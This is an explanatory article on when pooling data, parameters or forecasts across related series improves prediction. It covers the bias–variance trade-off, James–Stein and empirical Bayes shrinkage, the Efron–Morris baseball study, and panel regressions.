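# Pooling information from several forecasters or models: when it improves prediction and when it biases it

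## What can be pooled, and what pooling trades away

Pooling means using information from related cases to improve a prediction about one case. For example, a retailer that opened a shop ten weeks ago has ten weekly sales figures for that shop and years of figures for its older ones. A doctor running a small trial may also have the records of thousands of similar patients who did not take part. The *target* is the quantity, series or population that the forecaster wants to predict. A *source* is any other dataset, series, model or forecaster that supplies information about the target.

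In *When and Where to Transfer*, Yuan, Wang and Li (2026) describe the time-series version of the problem, in which the target group of series has too short a record to estimate reliably how its variables move over time and with one another, but several related groups have much longer records. They add that the benefit of borrowing from a related group depends on how well it matches the target's current behaviour, which can vary between groups and between periods of a single group's history.

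Pooling reduces the error due to chance but increases bias. Including older shops' sales in the estimate for the new shop adds observations, so chance affects the estimate less. But it also moves the estimate towards the older shops' level of sales, which may differ from the new shop's. Most of the subject is about working out which effect is larger.

### Data, parameters or forecasts

The most direct approach is to pool the raw data, fitting one model to all observations from the target and the sources. This requires access to everyone's records, and the records must measure the same thing in the same way.

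Pooling parameters is less demanding. Each dataset keeps its own model, and the forecaster makes some of the numbers in those models agree or pulls them closer together. A *shared parameter* is one that the forecaster assumes has the same value in several datasets or models. A model can share some parameters and keep others separate. Gelman and Hill's textbook chapter *Multilevel linear models* gives the example of a regression for radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground, across 85 counties in Minnesota. Each county can have its own baseline level while all 85 share one figure for the difference between a basement reading and a first-floor reading. Parameters are also easier to pass around than data. *Turning the information-sharing dial* (Hector and Martin, 2022) proposes a method for linear regression that needs only the source's estimate, its sample size and a measure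 of the estimate's precision, so the individual records can stay private.

The last possibility is *forecast combination*, which means averaging finished forecasts, with equal or estimated weights, without refitting the models behind them. Sometimes nothing else is available. A survey of professional forecasters yields their numbers and little about the data or reasoning that produced them. Econometricians long regarded this as second best, on the argument that whoever has all the information should put it into one model. Huang and Lee (2010), in *To Combine Forecasts or to Combine Information?*, showed that the argument can fail on a short record. They compared one large regression containing every predictor with an average of forecasts from two small regressions, each containing some of them. The average can win even when the large regression has exactly the right form, because the large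 regression has to estimate more coefficients from the same few observations. So the choice of what to pool affects accuracy even for a forecaster who has everything to hand. (How to set the weights in such an average is a subject in itself.)

### How far to pool

The options range from the *own-data estimate*, which uses only the target's data, to *complete pooling*, which fits a single set of parameters to the target and all the sources together. Forecasters who work with many time series call these local and global models. *Automobile demand forecasting* (2025) describes an intermediate approach for car sales, in which an algorithm sorts the series into groups and each group shares one model, though any series can end up in a group of its own.

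*Partial pooling*, or shrinkage, moves the own-data estimate part of the way towards a value shared with the sources. *Multilevel linear models* describes complete pooling as a "hard constraint" because it forces every county to have the same baseline. It describes partial pooling as a soft constraint, since the model lets the baselines differ but pulls them towards a common mean.

Comparing these options requires a measure of error. Suppose the forecaster drew many samples of the same size and computed an estimate from each. The *variance* of these estimates is their average squared distance from their own average, and their *bias* is the distance between that average and the truth. The *mean squared error*, which is the average squared distance between the estimates and the truth, equals the variance plus the square of the bias.

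That sum weights variance and squared bias equally by convention, but someone who cares more about bias could give it more weight. *Clustered Local Projections for Short and Ultra-Short Time Series* (2026) examines how much this would matter, using simulated series of 25 to 500 observations and local projections, which fit a separate regression for each number of periods ahead. Estimating each series on its own did better than pooling only when nearly all the weight was on bias, even for the long series. The simulation's design determines how alike the series are, so the result may not hold for series that are less alike.

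### A worked example

In the simplest case, a forecaster wants to estimate the mean of a target population and has n₀ = 10 observations from it and n₁ = 90 from a source population. The observations are independent, and each has a standard deviation of 10, so a variance of 100. The source's true mean differs from the target's by d.

The own-data estimate is the average of the ten target observations. It is unbiased and its variance is 100/10 = 10, so its mean squared error is 10 for any d.

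Complete pooling averages all hundred observations. The variance drops to 100/100 = 1. But ninety of the hundred come from a population whose mean is off by d, so the pooled average is off by 0.9d in expectation, and

error of complete pooling = 1 + 0.81d².

This comes to 4.24 when d = 2, less than half the own-data error, and 21.25 when d = 5, more than twice the own-data error. The second case is called *negative transfer*, where borrowing makes the prediction worse than one based on the target's data alone.

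The two methods tie where 1 + 0.81d² = 10. For any sample sizes and any common variance σ², complete pooling wins when

σ²/(n₀ + n₁) + [n₁/(n₀ + n₁)]² d² < σ²/n₀.

Moving the first term across leaves σ²n₁/[n₀(n₀ + n₁)] on the right, and dividing both sides by the squared fraction gives

d² < σ²(1/n₀ + 1/n₁).

With the numbers above, the right-hand side is 100 × (1/10 + 1/90) = 11.11, so complete pooling is better exactly when d is between about −3.33 and 3.33.

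Nothing forces a choice between the two extremes, though. The forecaster can put weight w on the source's average and 1 − w on the target's. The source's average has variance 100/90 = 1.11 and is off by d, so

error at weight w = (1 − w)² × 10 + w² × (1.11 + d²).

Chen, Owen and Shi (2013), in *Data enriched linear regression*, derived this formula in general form, with Google's television and internet panels in mind: a small panel of consumers drawn by probability sampling, and a potentially much larger one whose members had volunteered. Setting the slope of the formula to zero gives the best weight on the source,

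w* = 10/(10 + 1.11 + d²),

and substituting it back gives an error of 10 × (1 − w*).

| True difference d | Own-data error | Complete pooling error | Best weight on source | Error at best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 4.24 | 0.66 | 3.38 |
| 3.33 | 10 | 10 | 0.45 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 10 | 21.25 | 0.28 | 7.23 |
| 10 | 10 | 82 | 0.09 | 9.1 |

### A slightly wrong source can help

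At d = 2 the source is biased, and more source data would not remove the bias, but discarding the source would still roughly triple the error compared with the best mixture. Even at d = 5, where complete pooling makes the estimate substantially worse, a weight of 0.28 on the source cuts the error from 10 to 7.23. Any positive weight below twice the best one improves on the own-data estimate, so at d = 5 any weight up to about 0.55 helps. Hector and Martin proved a corresponding result for linear regression with normal errors. They showed that however different the source is, some range of settings of their "dial" gives a lower mean squared error than the target data alone, though the range narrows as the difference grows.

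Chen and colleagues also calculated how many extra target observations a biased source is worth. At d = 2, the best mixture is as accurate as about 30 target observations, so the 90 source observations are worth 20. Unlimited source data would be worth only σ²/d² = 25. At d = 5, the limit is 4. Because this limit doesn't grow with the target sample, source data can help a good deal when there are ten target observations but hardly at all when there are ten thousand.

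The threshold formula is consistent with this, since with 100 target observations instead of 10, complete pooling does better only when d is below about 1.45. A related pattern appears in *Prediction-Powered Data Fusion for Treatment Effect Estimation* (2026), which simulates a randomised trial as the target and non-randomised patient records as the source. For effects that vary with patients' characteristics, simply merging the two did worse than a method that allows for bias once the bias was large enough. That point lay somewhere between 0.5 and 0.75 standard deviations in a trial of 300, and between 0.25 and 0.5 in a trial of 3,000.

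In real demand data, pooling helps less as the target's history grows. Bai and Chu (2025), in *When Does Pooling Pay?*, forecast more than 19,000 series of sporadic demand, in which most periods have no sales. Their model pulls each item's estimates towards values learned from the whole collection. On the two of five collections where this helped most, switching it off raised the forecast loss by about 1% when items had their full history, and by 5% on one and 12% on the other when they had only six periods. Because these collections benefited most, the figures are closer to the upper end than to the average.

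Percentages like these can look small because the error in forecasting a single observation includes that observation's own randomness, which no estimate can remove. In the worked example, this adds 100 to every error. At d = 2, the own-data forecast has an error of 110 and the pooled forecast 104.24, an improvement of 5%, although pooling improved the estimate of the mean itself by 58%. The radon data show the same effect. Gelman (2005), in *Multilevel (hierarchical) modeling*, left out houses one at a time from a survey of 919 and predicted each from the rest, on a logarithmic scale. The typical error was 0.86 with no pooling of county baselines, 0.84 with complete pooling and 0.79 with partial pooling. Houses within a county vary with a standard deviation of about 0.76, so no method could have had a much lower error. The gap was wider when Gelman left out whole counties and predicted their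 averages, which are less noisy. The error was 0.50 with complete pooling and 0.40 with partial pooling. An own-data estimate was impossible in that test because the omitted county had no data left.

An estimate based only on a county's own data can be very unreliable. In the survey, Lac Qui Parle County had the highest average radon level of all 85 counties, but that average came from only two houses.

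### The right weight depends on a number nobody has

Only an *oracle*, an imaginary forecaster who knows d in advance, could use the best weights in the table. *Shrinkage through multiple identifiability* (2026) discusses an oracle that uses the target alone when the bias is large compared with the noise in the target's estimate, and pools as if there were no bias when it is small. This rule loses less accuracy than one might expect. In the worked example, it does worst relative to the best weight at the threshold, where its error is 10 against 5.5 for the best weight. Knowing d even roughly would therefore help a lot.

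The forecaster can estimate d from the gap between the two sample averages. This estimate is unbiased, but its variance is the sum of the two averages' variances, 10 + 1.11, which gives a standard error of 3.33. Oberst, D'Amour and colleagues (2022) show more generally, in *Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators*, that when the two estimates are independent, the source's bias is at least as hard to estimate as the target quantity itself. A forecaster with little target data therefore also lacks the data needed to judge whether the source is any good.

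The standard error of the gap equals the threshold for complete pooling because both are the square root of σ²(1/n₀ + 1/n₁). Suppose the forecaster pools completely whenever the observed gap is below this threshold, 3.33, and the averages follow a normal distribution. The forecaster will then wrongly reject a source with no true difference about 32% of the time, and wrongly accept one with a true difference of 5 about 30% of the time.

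Using the gap to estimate a weight, rather than to make a yes-or-no decision, makes these mistakes less severe but doesn't eliminate them. Oberst and colleagues simulated several such rules and recorded each one's "bias threshold", the largest bias at which it still beats the own-data estimate. In their basic setting, nearly all the rules performed worst when the bias was three to five times the standard error of the own-data estimate. A bias of that size is large enough to worsen the estimate but still hard to detect. Much larger biases did less harm under most of the rules, because the gap then made the bias easy to detect and the source's weight fell towards zero.

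When there are several sources, Yuan and colleagues point out that putting all the weight on the one closest to the target minimises the mismatch but can raise the variance. Suppose one source differs from the target by 1 and has 5 observations, while another differs by 2 and has 90, and both have a standard deviation of 10. The mean squared error, which is the variance plus the squared difference, is 20 + 1 = 21 for the closer source alone and 1.11 + 4 = 5.11 for the more distant one.

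In regressions, the harm from pooling also depends on the values of the predictors in the period being forecast. *Panel Data Forecasting* (Pick and Timmermann, 2024) shows that the forecast error contains the differences between the series' coefficients multiplied by those values. If two shops differ only in how strongly their customers respond to a price cut, a pooled model does no harm in a week when the price stays the same, but it may do a lot of harm in the week of a big sale.

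### Two reasons a source can mislead

So far, the source has introduced bias only because its true mean differs from the target's. This real difference between the parameter values of target and sources is called *heterogeneity*. If one shop sells 100 loaves a day on average and another sells 120, the average number of loaves is a good description of each, and with enough days of data each shop's own average will come out right. Bias enters only when the estimate for one shop borrows data from the other.

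A model is *misspecified* when no choice of parameter values lets it describe its data correctly. A common cause is a missing predictor. Huang and Lee give the example of forecasting a country's output growth without figures for spending on research and brand building, which may matter a lot but are usually unavailable. Another cause is assuming the wrong shape for a relationship. Suppose that a city's extra electricity demand, in megawatts, equals the square of the number of degrees by which the temperature departs from 18°C, because people heat their homes when it is cold and cool them when it is hot. A forecaster who fits a straight line to this curve will get the wrong answer from any amount of data. As the record grows, the line settles on what statisticians call its pseudo-true value, which is only the best approximation a straight line can give.

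Misspecification can also look like heterogeneity. Take two cities with this same demand curve, one with temperatures spread evenly around 8°C and the other with temperatures spread just as widely around 28°C. A straight line fitted to the cold city's data slopes down by 20 megawatts per degree, while one fitted to the hot city's data slopes up by 20. A forecaster comparing the slopes would conclude that the cities behave in opposite ways and refuse to pool them. Fitting one straight line to equal amounts of data from both cities would be no better, since the line would be flat, implying that temperature has no effect. Because the cities share the same demand curve, a forecaster who fitted a curve instead could pool them completely without adding bias.

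## Partial pooling: moving each estimate towards a common value

A forecaster with one target and one source must judge how much the two really differ from a single noisy gap. Estimating a whole set of shops or counties makes this easier, because the spread of all their averages indicates how large the real differences tend to be. Each shop or county is both a target and a source for the others.

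### Stein's result

Suppose a forecaster is estimating several unknown means and has an average for each, with normally distributed error and the same known variance. The obvious estimate of each mean is its own average. *Inadmissibility of the Usual Estimator for the Mean of a Multivariate Normal* (Stein, 1956) proved that with three or more means, another method has a lower expected total squared error, whatever the true means are.

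James and Stein, in *Estimation with Quadratic Loss*, gave an explicit formula in 1961. The forecaster picks a point m before seeing the data and adds up the squared distances between the averages and m. If S is this sum and xᵢ is the average for unit i, the estimate for that unit is

m + [1 − (k − 2)V/S] × (xᵢ − m).

The fraction (k − 2)V/S is the weight on the common point. Most forecasters have no such point in mind, so they use the average of all the xᵢ. In that case k − 3 replaces k − 2, and the result needs at least four means. A weight above 1 would move each estimate past the common point, so in practice statisticians cap the weight at 1, which lowers the error further.

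The own-data estimates have an expected total squared error of kV. With three or more means, the James–Stein total is 2V when all the true means equal m. It rises towards kV as the true means move away from m, but always stays below it. With one or two means, any method that does better than the own-data estimates for some true values does worse for others.

Many textbooks call this result Stein's paradox because it holds even when the means are unrelated. They could be the weight of a breed of sheep, the rainfall in Lima and the length of a phone call, each divided by its standard error to put them on the same scale. Shrinking all three estimates towards one point would still lower the expected total error.

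The formula is guaranteed to reduce total error even when the quantities are unrelated, but the reduction is large enough to matter only when the true values lie fairly close to m. With ten means and V = 1, the formula reduces total error by at least 35% if the squared distances of the true means from m add up to 10, but by only about 0.6% if they add up to 1,000.

### Why shrinking works

Random errors tend to make the averages more spread out than the true means, even though each average is unbiased. In expectation, the sum of their squared distances from m exceeds that of the true means by kV. Shrinking the averages towards m removes some of this excess.

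The best amount of shrinkage follows from the same trade-off as before. If the forecaster moves every average a fraction w of the way to m, and D is the sum of the squared distances between the true means and m, then

expected total error = (1 − w)²kV + w²D,

which is smallest at w = kV/(kV + D). Nobody knows D. But the expected value of S is exactly kV + D, so kV/S is a natural estimate of the best weight. It tends to be too large, because an S that is low by chance raises the fraction by more than an equally high S lowers it. Putting k − 2 in place of k corrects for this. With two means the corrected weight is zero, and the estimates stay where they are.

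Suppose six new shops have ten weeks of sales each, so that V = 10 as in the earlier example. Their averages are 95, 98, 99, 101, 102 and 105. The overall average is 100, and S = 25 + 4 + 1 + 1 + 4 + 25 = 60. The weight on the overall average is 3 × 10/60 = 0.5, so each shop's estimate moves halfway towards 100, giving 97.5, 99, 99.5, 100.5, 101 and 102.5.

### Eighteen baseball players

Efron and Morris (1975) ran the best-known test of the formula in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*. They used the batting averages (the share of at-bats that produce a hit) of 18 major-league players after 45 at-bats in the 1970 season to predict each player's average over the rest of the season. They chose Roberto Clemente because he was an unusually good hitter and would make the test harder. The other 17 were all the players whom the *New York Times* listed with exactly 45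 at-bats on either of two dates.

Efron and Morris converted the averages to a scale on which each had a variance of about 1, and found a weight of 0.79 on the overall average. The early averages ranged from .156 to .400, and the shrunken estimates from .239 to .290. Shrinking the early averages reduced the total squared error from 17.56 to 5.01 and gave estimates closer to the truth for 15 of the 18 players.

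The conditions favoured pooling, since 45 at-bats are few and professional hitters are much alike. The figures in their table imply a total of about 5.7 if every player is given the overall average, so most of the improvement came from pooling heavily and little from tuning the weight.

### Where the weight comes from

Efron and Morris also showed how the formula arises from a model of the units themselves. Suppose that the true means vary around a common value M with variance A, as if someone had drawn them from a single population. By the same calculation as above, with A in place of D/k, the best weight on the common value is

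w = V/(V + A).

This resembles the best weight for a single source, with the variance between units in place of one squared difference.

The observed averages vary around M with variance V + A, so the forecaster can estimate A by subtracting V from their sample variance. Statisticians call this *empirical Bayes* because it uses the data to estimate the population distribution that a Bayesian would specify in advance. In the six-shop example, the averages have a sample variance of 60/5 = 12, which gives A = 2 and a weight of 10/12 = 0.83. Morris (1983), in *Parametric Empirical Bayes Inference*, multiplies this weight by (k − 3)/(k − 1) to allow for the small number of units. Here that factor is 3/5, which brings the weight back to 0.5.

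Partial pooling reduces error less when there are few units. If A really is 2, a forecaster who knew both M and A would have an average squared error of 1.67 per shop, against 10 for the own-data estimates. By Morris's formula, a forecaster who has to estimate M and A gets 5.83 with six shops, 2.92 with twenty and 2.08 with sixty. Each shop still has only ten weeks of sales, but the extra shops make the weight and the common value more accurate.

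The James–Stein formula assumes that every unit has the same variance, which is rare in practice. The empirical Bayes weight can use a separate V for each unit, so units with less data move further. Efron and Morris applied a version of this to blood tests for toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, from 5,171 people in 36 cities in El Salvador. The city with the highest raw rate was 29% above the level predicted from its residents' ages, but its standard error was 30 percentage points. Shrinkage reduced its figure to 3.5%. The next city, at 21%, had a standard error of only 4 points, and shrinkage reduced its figure only to 19%. The ranking of the cities therefore changed, which cannot happen when all the variances are equal.

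Estimates can also be moved towards a separate prediction for each unit instead of a single common value. Morris describes how Fay and Herriot estimated income per head for American localities of fewer than 500 people, where the 1970 census sample was too small to be reliable. They moved each locality's figure towards a prediction from a regression on house values and tax returns. Forecasters of house prices and inflation apply the same idea to regression coefficients. In all the applications Morris lists, shrinkage predicted new data better than the traditional estimates did, but Morris was listing successes, and there may be more failures than the article suggests.

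### Exchangeability, and the trouble with few sources

Empirical Bayes methods estimate M and A, then treat the estimates as exact. *Hierarchical Bayes* instead gives M and A prior distributions, which describe what the forecaster believes about them before seeing the data. It then averages over the values that remain plausible after seeing the data.

In their basic form, both approaches treat the units as *exchangeable*, meaning that the forecaster has no prior reason to treat any of them as different from the rest, so swapping the names of two shops would not change the model. Exchangeable units can still differ a great deal, since A may be large, but the assumption rules out knowing beforehand which shops will have high values. If the forecaster does know something, such as which shops are in city centres, a regression can account for it, and only the remaining differences need to be exchangeable.

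When there are many units, the data largely determine A, but when there are few, the prior has a strong influence. In the six-shop example, a 95% confidence interval for A runs from 0 to about 62, so the right weight on the common value could be anywhere from 0.14 to 1. Two priors that both sound neutral give different answers. The average weight is 0.39 if the forecaster treats all values of the variance A as equally likely in advance, and 0.61 if the forecaster instead treats all values of the standard deviation √A as equally likely. The best shop's estimate is about 103 under the first prior and 102 under the second. With sixty shops and the same sample variance, the two weights would be closer, at 0.77 and 0.84. A forecaster with few sources should therefore try more than one prior and check whether the forecast changes.

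Averaging over possible values of A also improves margins of error, which are too narrow if the forecaster treats the weight as known. Morris derived intervals from an uninformative prior in *Interval estimation for empirical bayes generalizations of Stein's estimator*. In one application, they were 37% shorter than the usual intervals and still contained the true values more often than their stated rate.

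### The unusual unit

Stein's theorem concerns the total error over all the units, so it does not guarantee a better estimate for any single target. Under the model with a common population, partial pooling does improve the estimate for each unit, but only on average over the values that the unit might have had. It can make the estimate much worse for a unit whose true value lies far from the others.

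Clemente had hit .400 in the first 45 at-bats, and the formula moved this to .290. Over the rest of the season Clemente hit .346, so the shrunken estimate was slightly further off than the raw one. One season can't show whether that was bad luck, but a simulation in the textbook chapter *James–Stein Estimation and Ridge Regression* can. It uses a partly artificial version of the data with 90 at-bats per player, treats each player's later average as the true ability, and generates 1,000 early seasons from it. Shrinkage reduced the total mean squared error from 0.0384 to 0.0235, but it did worse than the raw average for four players, the two best and the two worst. For Clemente, the typical error rose from .049 to .077, and the shrunken estimate was too low in all 1,000 simulations.

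According to Efron and Morris, partially pooling k units can raise the expected squared error for one unit to about k/4 times that of the estimate from its own data alone. This maximum grows as more units are added, and with 18 units it is 4.60 times.

As a remedy, Efron and Morris (1972) had proposed *limited translation*, which caps how far the formula can move any one estimate. Most units need only a modest adjustment, so the cap doesn't affect them, while an extreme unit moves only as far as the cap. In the baseball data, one version of the rule sets the cap at 0.68 standard errors. This lowers the worst-case error for a single unit from 4.60 to 1.52 times the error from using that unit's data alone, and keeps 80% of the expected reduction in error. Clemente's estimate becomes .351, close to the actual .346.

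The cap can also make estimates worse, because an extreme average can come from an ordinary unit with bad luck. Thurman Munson started the season at .178 and then hit .316. Full shrinkage corrected most of that poor start, whereas the cap kept his estimate close to .178 and raised the largest error among the 18 players from 1.08 to 1.49 standard errors. The total squared error rose from 5.01 to about 5.8. A slightly looser cap would have lowered the total to about 4.5, but nobody could have known that in April.

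Outside knowledge works better than any cap here. The textbook chapter points out that a baseball fan would have known that Clemente had led the league over the previous several years and did not belong in a pool with 17 ordinary hitters. Someone who followed the sport would therefore not have considered the players exchangeable. When no such knowledge is available, some priors use the data to discount a doubtful source.

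### From estimates to decisions

Forecasts often inform a decision, such as how much stock to order, and the cost of a forecast error is seldom proportional to its square. In *Data-Pooling in Stochastic Optimization*, Gupta and Kallus (2019) asked whether pooling still helps a firm making thousands of separate decisions with little data on each.

They began with squared error. Their theorem covers a large number of unrelated problems, each of which consists of estimating a mean from the same small number of observations. The forecaster fixes an *anchor*, a distribution towards which to shrink, and estimates the amount of shrinkage from all the data. As the number of problems grows, the average saving per problem approaches

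V²/(V + A),

where V is now the average sampling variance and A the average squared distance between the true means and the anchor's. This is always positive. Unlike James and Stein's result, the theorem doesn't need normal data, but it holds only in the limit of many problems, whereas theirs holds from three means upwards.

For other kinds of cost, Gupta and Kallus choose the amount of shrinkage by its effect on the decisions. Their method adds α imaginary observations from the anchor to each problem's real ones, so the anchor's weight is α/(n + α) in a problem with n real observations. For each candidate α, the forecaster removes one observation, makes the decision from the rest, and records what that decision would have cost on the removed observation. After repeating this for every observation in every problem, the forecaster picks the α with the lowest total cost. For two broad classes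 of problem, Gupta and Kallus proved that the resulting cost approaches the cost of using the best α for that anchor. The gap shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of problems, even if each problem has only a few observations.

Here, however, unlike under squared error, there may be no amount of pooling that helps. Suppose each of many products sells either one unit or none on a given day, and a missed sale costs as much as an unsold unit. The shop should then stock any product whose chance of selling is above one half. Suppose every product's chance is above one half, but the anchor is below it. Shrinking can move an estimate from above one half to below it but never the reverse, so it can only change decisions to stock a product, which were right. Any shrinkage therefore leaves costs the same or raises them, even though some amount would have improved the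 estimates themselves.

Gupta and Kallus explain such cases by a trade-off between how well a decision fits the problem's own data and how much it would change if one observation were missing. Pooling worsens the fit but usually makes decisions more stable. In the stocking example, though, a little pooling pushes the estimated chances towards one half, where the decision flips, so it worsens both the fit and the stability.

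Conversely, pooling can help even when the units look nothing alike. For example, a shop's products might each have their own usual level of daily demand, but demand for every product jumps to the same peak on 10% of days. If running out is so expensive that the shop should meet demand on 95% of days, the right order for every product is the peak. A ten-day record contains no peak days about 35% of the time, and a shop relying on it would then order too little. If the products' average demands are far apart, the James–Stein weight is small and barely helps. Pooling completely towards an anchor that includes the peak gives the right order every time.

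Gupta and Kallus tested their method on daily sales from 1,115 shops of a European pharmacy chain. They treated each shop's total sales as demand for one product and aimed to meet that demand on 95% of days. In simulations based on these sales, with many shops and about ten days of data per shop, their method reduced costs by 10–15% compared with deciding for each shop separately. Shrinkage designed for squared error reduced them by 5–10%. Their method saved more because it pooled more. With many shops, it gave the anchor at least three times the weight of a shop's own data, while the squared-error rule hardly pooled at all because the shops' average daily sales ranged from about 3,200 to 23,400.

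A test on the actual sales ranked the methods in the same order. It drew both the ten training days and the ten test days at random from the whole record, so it shows that pooling works with short records but provides little evidence of how well it would work when demand changes over time.

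## Sharing regression parameters across related series

The shrinkage formulas above each estimate one number per unit, such as a shop's average sales. Many forecasts instead come from regressions, which have several coefficients for each series, and the forecaster can share all, some or none of them across series. Economists call a set of N related series, each with T periods of data, a *panel*. Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann (2026), in *Forecasting with panel data*, compared the main ways of sharing, first mathematically and then on simulated and real data.

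With a single predictor, their model for series i in period t is

yᵢₜ = αᵢ + βᵢxᵢₜ + εᵢₜ.

Here y is the outcome, such as a shop's weekly sales, and x is a predictor whose value the forecaster knows in advance, such as the price the shop will charge. Each shop has its own intercept αᵢ and slope βᵢ, and ε is random noise.

### Estimation cost and heterogeneity cost

If the forecaster fits a separate regression to each shop, having to estimate the coefficients adds h/T to the mean squared error averaged over many shops, on top of the noise that no method can remove. The size of h depends on the noise and on the value of the predictor in the week of the forecast. When prices don't react to past noise and every shop has the same noise variance σ²,

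h = σ²(1 + z²),

where z is the distance between the price in the forecast week and the shop's average price, in standard deviations. This estimation cost is the same whether the shops are alike or not, and it halves when the record doubles in length.

Complete pooling fits one intercept and one slope to all the shops. This almost eliminates the estimation cost. Kutta, Schumann and Dette (2025), in *Inference for Forecasting Accuracy*, show that the variance of pooled forecasts shrinks in proportion to 1/(NT), compared with 1/T for own-data forecasts. But the shared coefficients are wrong for any shop that differs from the rest. Pesaran and colleagues use Δ for the average squared error that this causes. Suppose that prices have the same average and spread at every shop, that the intercept is a shop's expected sales at the average price, and that intercepts and slopes vary independently of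 each other and of prices. Then

Δ = Var(α) + z²Var(β).

Δ comes from real differences between the shops, so adding weeks or shops does not reduce it. With many shops, complete pooling has a lower average error than separate regressions when Δ is less than h/T. Unless the shops are identical, separate regressions become as accurate as complete pooling once the record is long enough.

As an example, suppose the noise variance is 100, the intercepts vary across shops with variance 2 and the slopes with variance 6.

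| Price in the forecast week | Own-data cost, T = 20 | Own-data cost, T = 40 | Pooling cost | Record length at which they tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 5 | 2.5 | 2 | 50 weeks |
| 1 standard deviation away | 10 | 5 | 8 | 25 weeks |
| 2 standard deviations away | 25 | 12.5 | 26 | 19 weeks |

An error in the slope affects the forecast more as the price moves away from its average, whether the error comes from noise in a short record or from sharing the slope with other shops. Which effect grows faster depends on how the shops differ. In the table, slopes vary more than intercepts, so separate regressions do relatively better at unusual prices. If the two variances were swapped, pooling would do relatively better at unusual prices. The two methods would then tie at 17 weeks of data for an average price and at 36 weeks for a price two standard deviations away.

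Forecasters often decide whether to pool by testing whether the slopes are equal. Kutta and colleagues argue that this is the wrong standard. Equal slopes are enough to justify pooling, but pooling can also reduce error when slopes differ, as in the table. And when there are many series, the tests pick up differences too small to matter for forecasting. They instead estimate the difference between the forecast errors of pooled and separate estimation directly, with a confidence interval, at predictor values the forecaster chooses. They developed the theory for slopes that differ by amounts proportional to 1/√T, where the squared bias from pooling is similar in size to the variance it removes and the choice is hardest. The interval remains valid when noise is correlated over time and between series, provided the correlation fades with distance.

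### When coefficients are related to the predictors

The simple formula for Δ assumes that coefficients are unrelated to the predictors, but in practice they are often related. For example, a shop whose customers respond strongly to discounts may discount more often, so its prices vary more. Economists call this *correlated heterogeneity*. A series whose predictor varies more has more influence on a pooled regression, so the shared slope ends up closer to the slopes of the shops that discount often than to the average slope.

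In models that use past outcomes as predictors, correlated heterogeneity is almost unavoidable. Take the simplest such model, in which each outcome is a multiple of the previous one plus noise:

yᵢₜ = βᵢyᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + εᵢₜ.

The variance of the outcome is σ²/(1 − βᵢ²), so a series with a larger coefficient varies more. Since each outcome is also the predictor for the next period, the coefficient itself determines how much the predictor varies. Suppose that half the series have a coefficient of 0.5 and half have 0.9, with a noise variance of 1. The outcomes then have variances of 1.33 and 5.26, and with plenty of data the pooled coefficient settles on

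(0.5 × 1.33 + 0.9 × 5.26)/(1.33 + 5.26) = 0.82,

although the average coefficient is 0.7. Pesaran and Smith had studied pooled models of this kind in 1995, in *Estimating Long-Run Relationships from Dynamic Heterogeneous Panels*, and likewise found an error that remains however many series and periods there are. Pesaran and colleagues identify one exception in the simple model, where the coefficients are spread symmetrically around zero. The series with positive and negative coefficients then vary equally, and their influences cancel.

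This is a bigger problem for someone who wants to know the average coefficient than for someone who wants forecasts. An estimate of 0.82 is poor when the average is 0.7. But if every series must have the same coefficient, 0.82 gives the lowest average forecast error, because a wrong coefficient adds more error where the predictor varies more. Using 0.7 for every series would add 0.13 to the mean squared error, whereas 0.82 adds 0.085. With 0.82, the increase is about 0.03 for the series with a coefficient of 0.9 and 0.14 for those with 0.5.

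The forecast error that heterogeneity adds, Δ, can also change a lot even when the coefficients' spread stays the same. Pesaran and colleagues calculated Δ for the same model with coefficients spread evenly over an interval of width 1. When they moved the centre of the interval from 0.3 to just under 0.5, Δ rose from 0.12 to 0.33. The largest coefficients were then close to 1, and the series with those coefficients varied enormously.

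### Sharing slopes but not intercepts

A *fixed effects* model gives each series its own intercept but gives all series the same slopes. It suits series that have different levels but respond to the predictors in similar ways. The forecaster estimates the shared slopes from each series' movements around its own average, then sets each intercept so that the fitted line passes through that series' average point.

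With many shops, the cost under the assumptions of the earlier example is

σ²/T + z²Var(β).

The first part is the error from estimating each intercept from one shop's data, and the second is the error from sharing a slope that differs between shops. Comparing their total with the other two errors shows that, away from the average price, sharing the slope helps if Var(β) is below σ²/T, and sharing the intercept helps if Var(α) is below that same threshold.

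In the shop example with T = 20, σ²/T is 5. The intercepts have a variance of 2 and the slopes a variance of 6, so fixed effects share the wrong coefficient. At a price one standard deviation from average, they add 11 to the expected squared error, compared with 10 for separate regressions and 8 for complete pooling. If the intercepts had a variance of 20 and the slopes a variance of 1, fixed effects would add only 6, separate regressions 10, and complete pooling 21.

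Pick and Timmermann point out that fixed effects models do not pool the intercepts across series, which makes the intercept estimates imprecise when T is small. *Random effects* models reduce this problem by partially pooling the intercepts. However, standard versions assume that the intercepts are unrelated to the predictors, and their forecasts are biased if this is false. Fixed effects models do not need that assumption.

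### Combining own-data and pooled forecasts

A forecaster can also make both forecasts and average them, with weight ω on the own-data forecast and 1 − ω on the pooled one. If the predictors don't react to past noise and there are many series, the weight with the lowest average error is

ω* = Δ/(Δ + h/T).

In the shop example with 20 weeks of data and a price one standard deviation from average, this is 8/(8 + 10) = 0.44. The combination's error is 4.4, compared with 8 for complete pooling and 10 for separate regressions. The gain is large because the two forecasts go wrong for unrelated reasons.

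When the predictors include past outcomes, the two errors can be related. In a short record, a regression on past outcomes gives biased coefficients even for a single series, and this bias may depend on the same features that make the series differ. Pesaran and colleagues allow for this with an extra term ψ:

ω* = (Δ − ψ/T)/(Δ + h/T − 2ψ/T).

Estimating ψ requires knowing how large the bias is. To estimate the bias, we can split each record into halves, fit the regression to each half, and subtract the full-record estimate from the average of the two half-record estimates. Because the bias is roughly proportional to 1/T, where T is the record length, it is about twice as large in the half-record estimates, so the difference estimates the bias in the full-record estimate.

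To estimate Δ, the forecaster again has to subtract the expected contribution of noise from the observed spread, this time of the estimated coefficients. The weight also has to be kept between 0 and 1. Pick and Timmermann report a simulation with a single predictor and estimated weights, in which the combination did slightly worse than complete pooling when the series were identical, but better than both of the forecasts it combined once the series differed enough.

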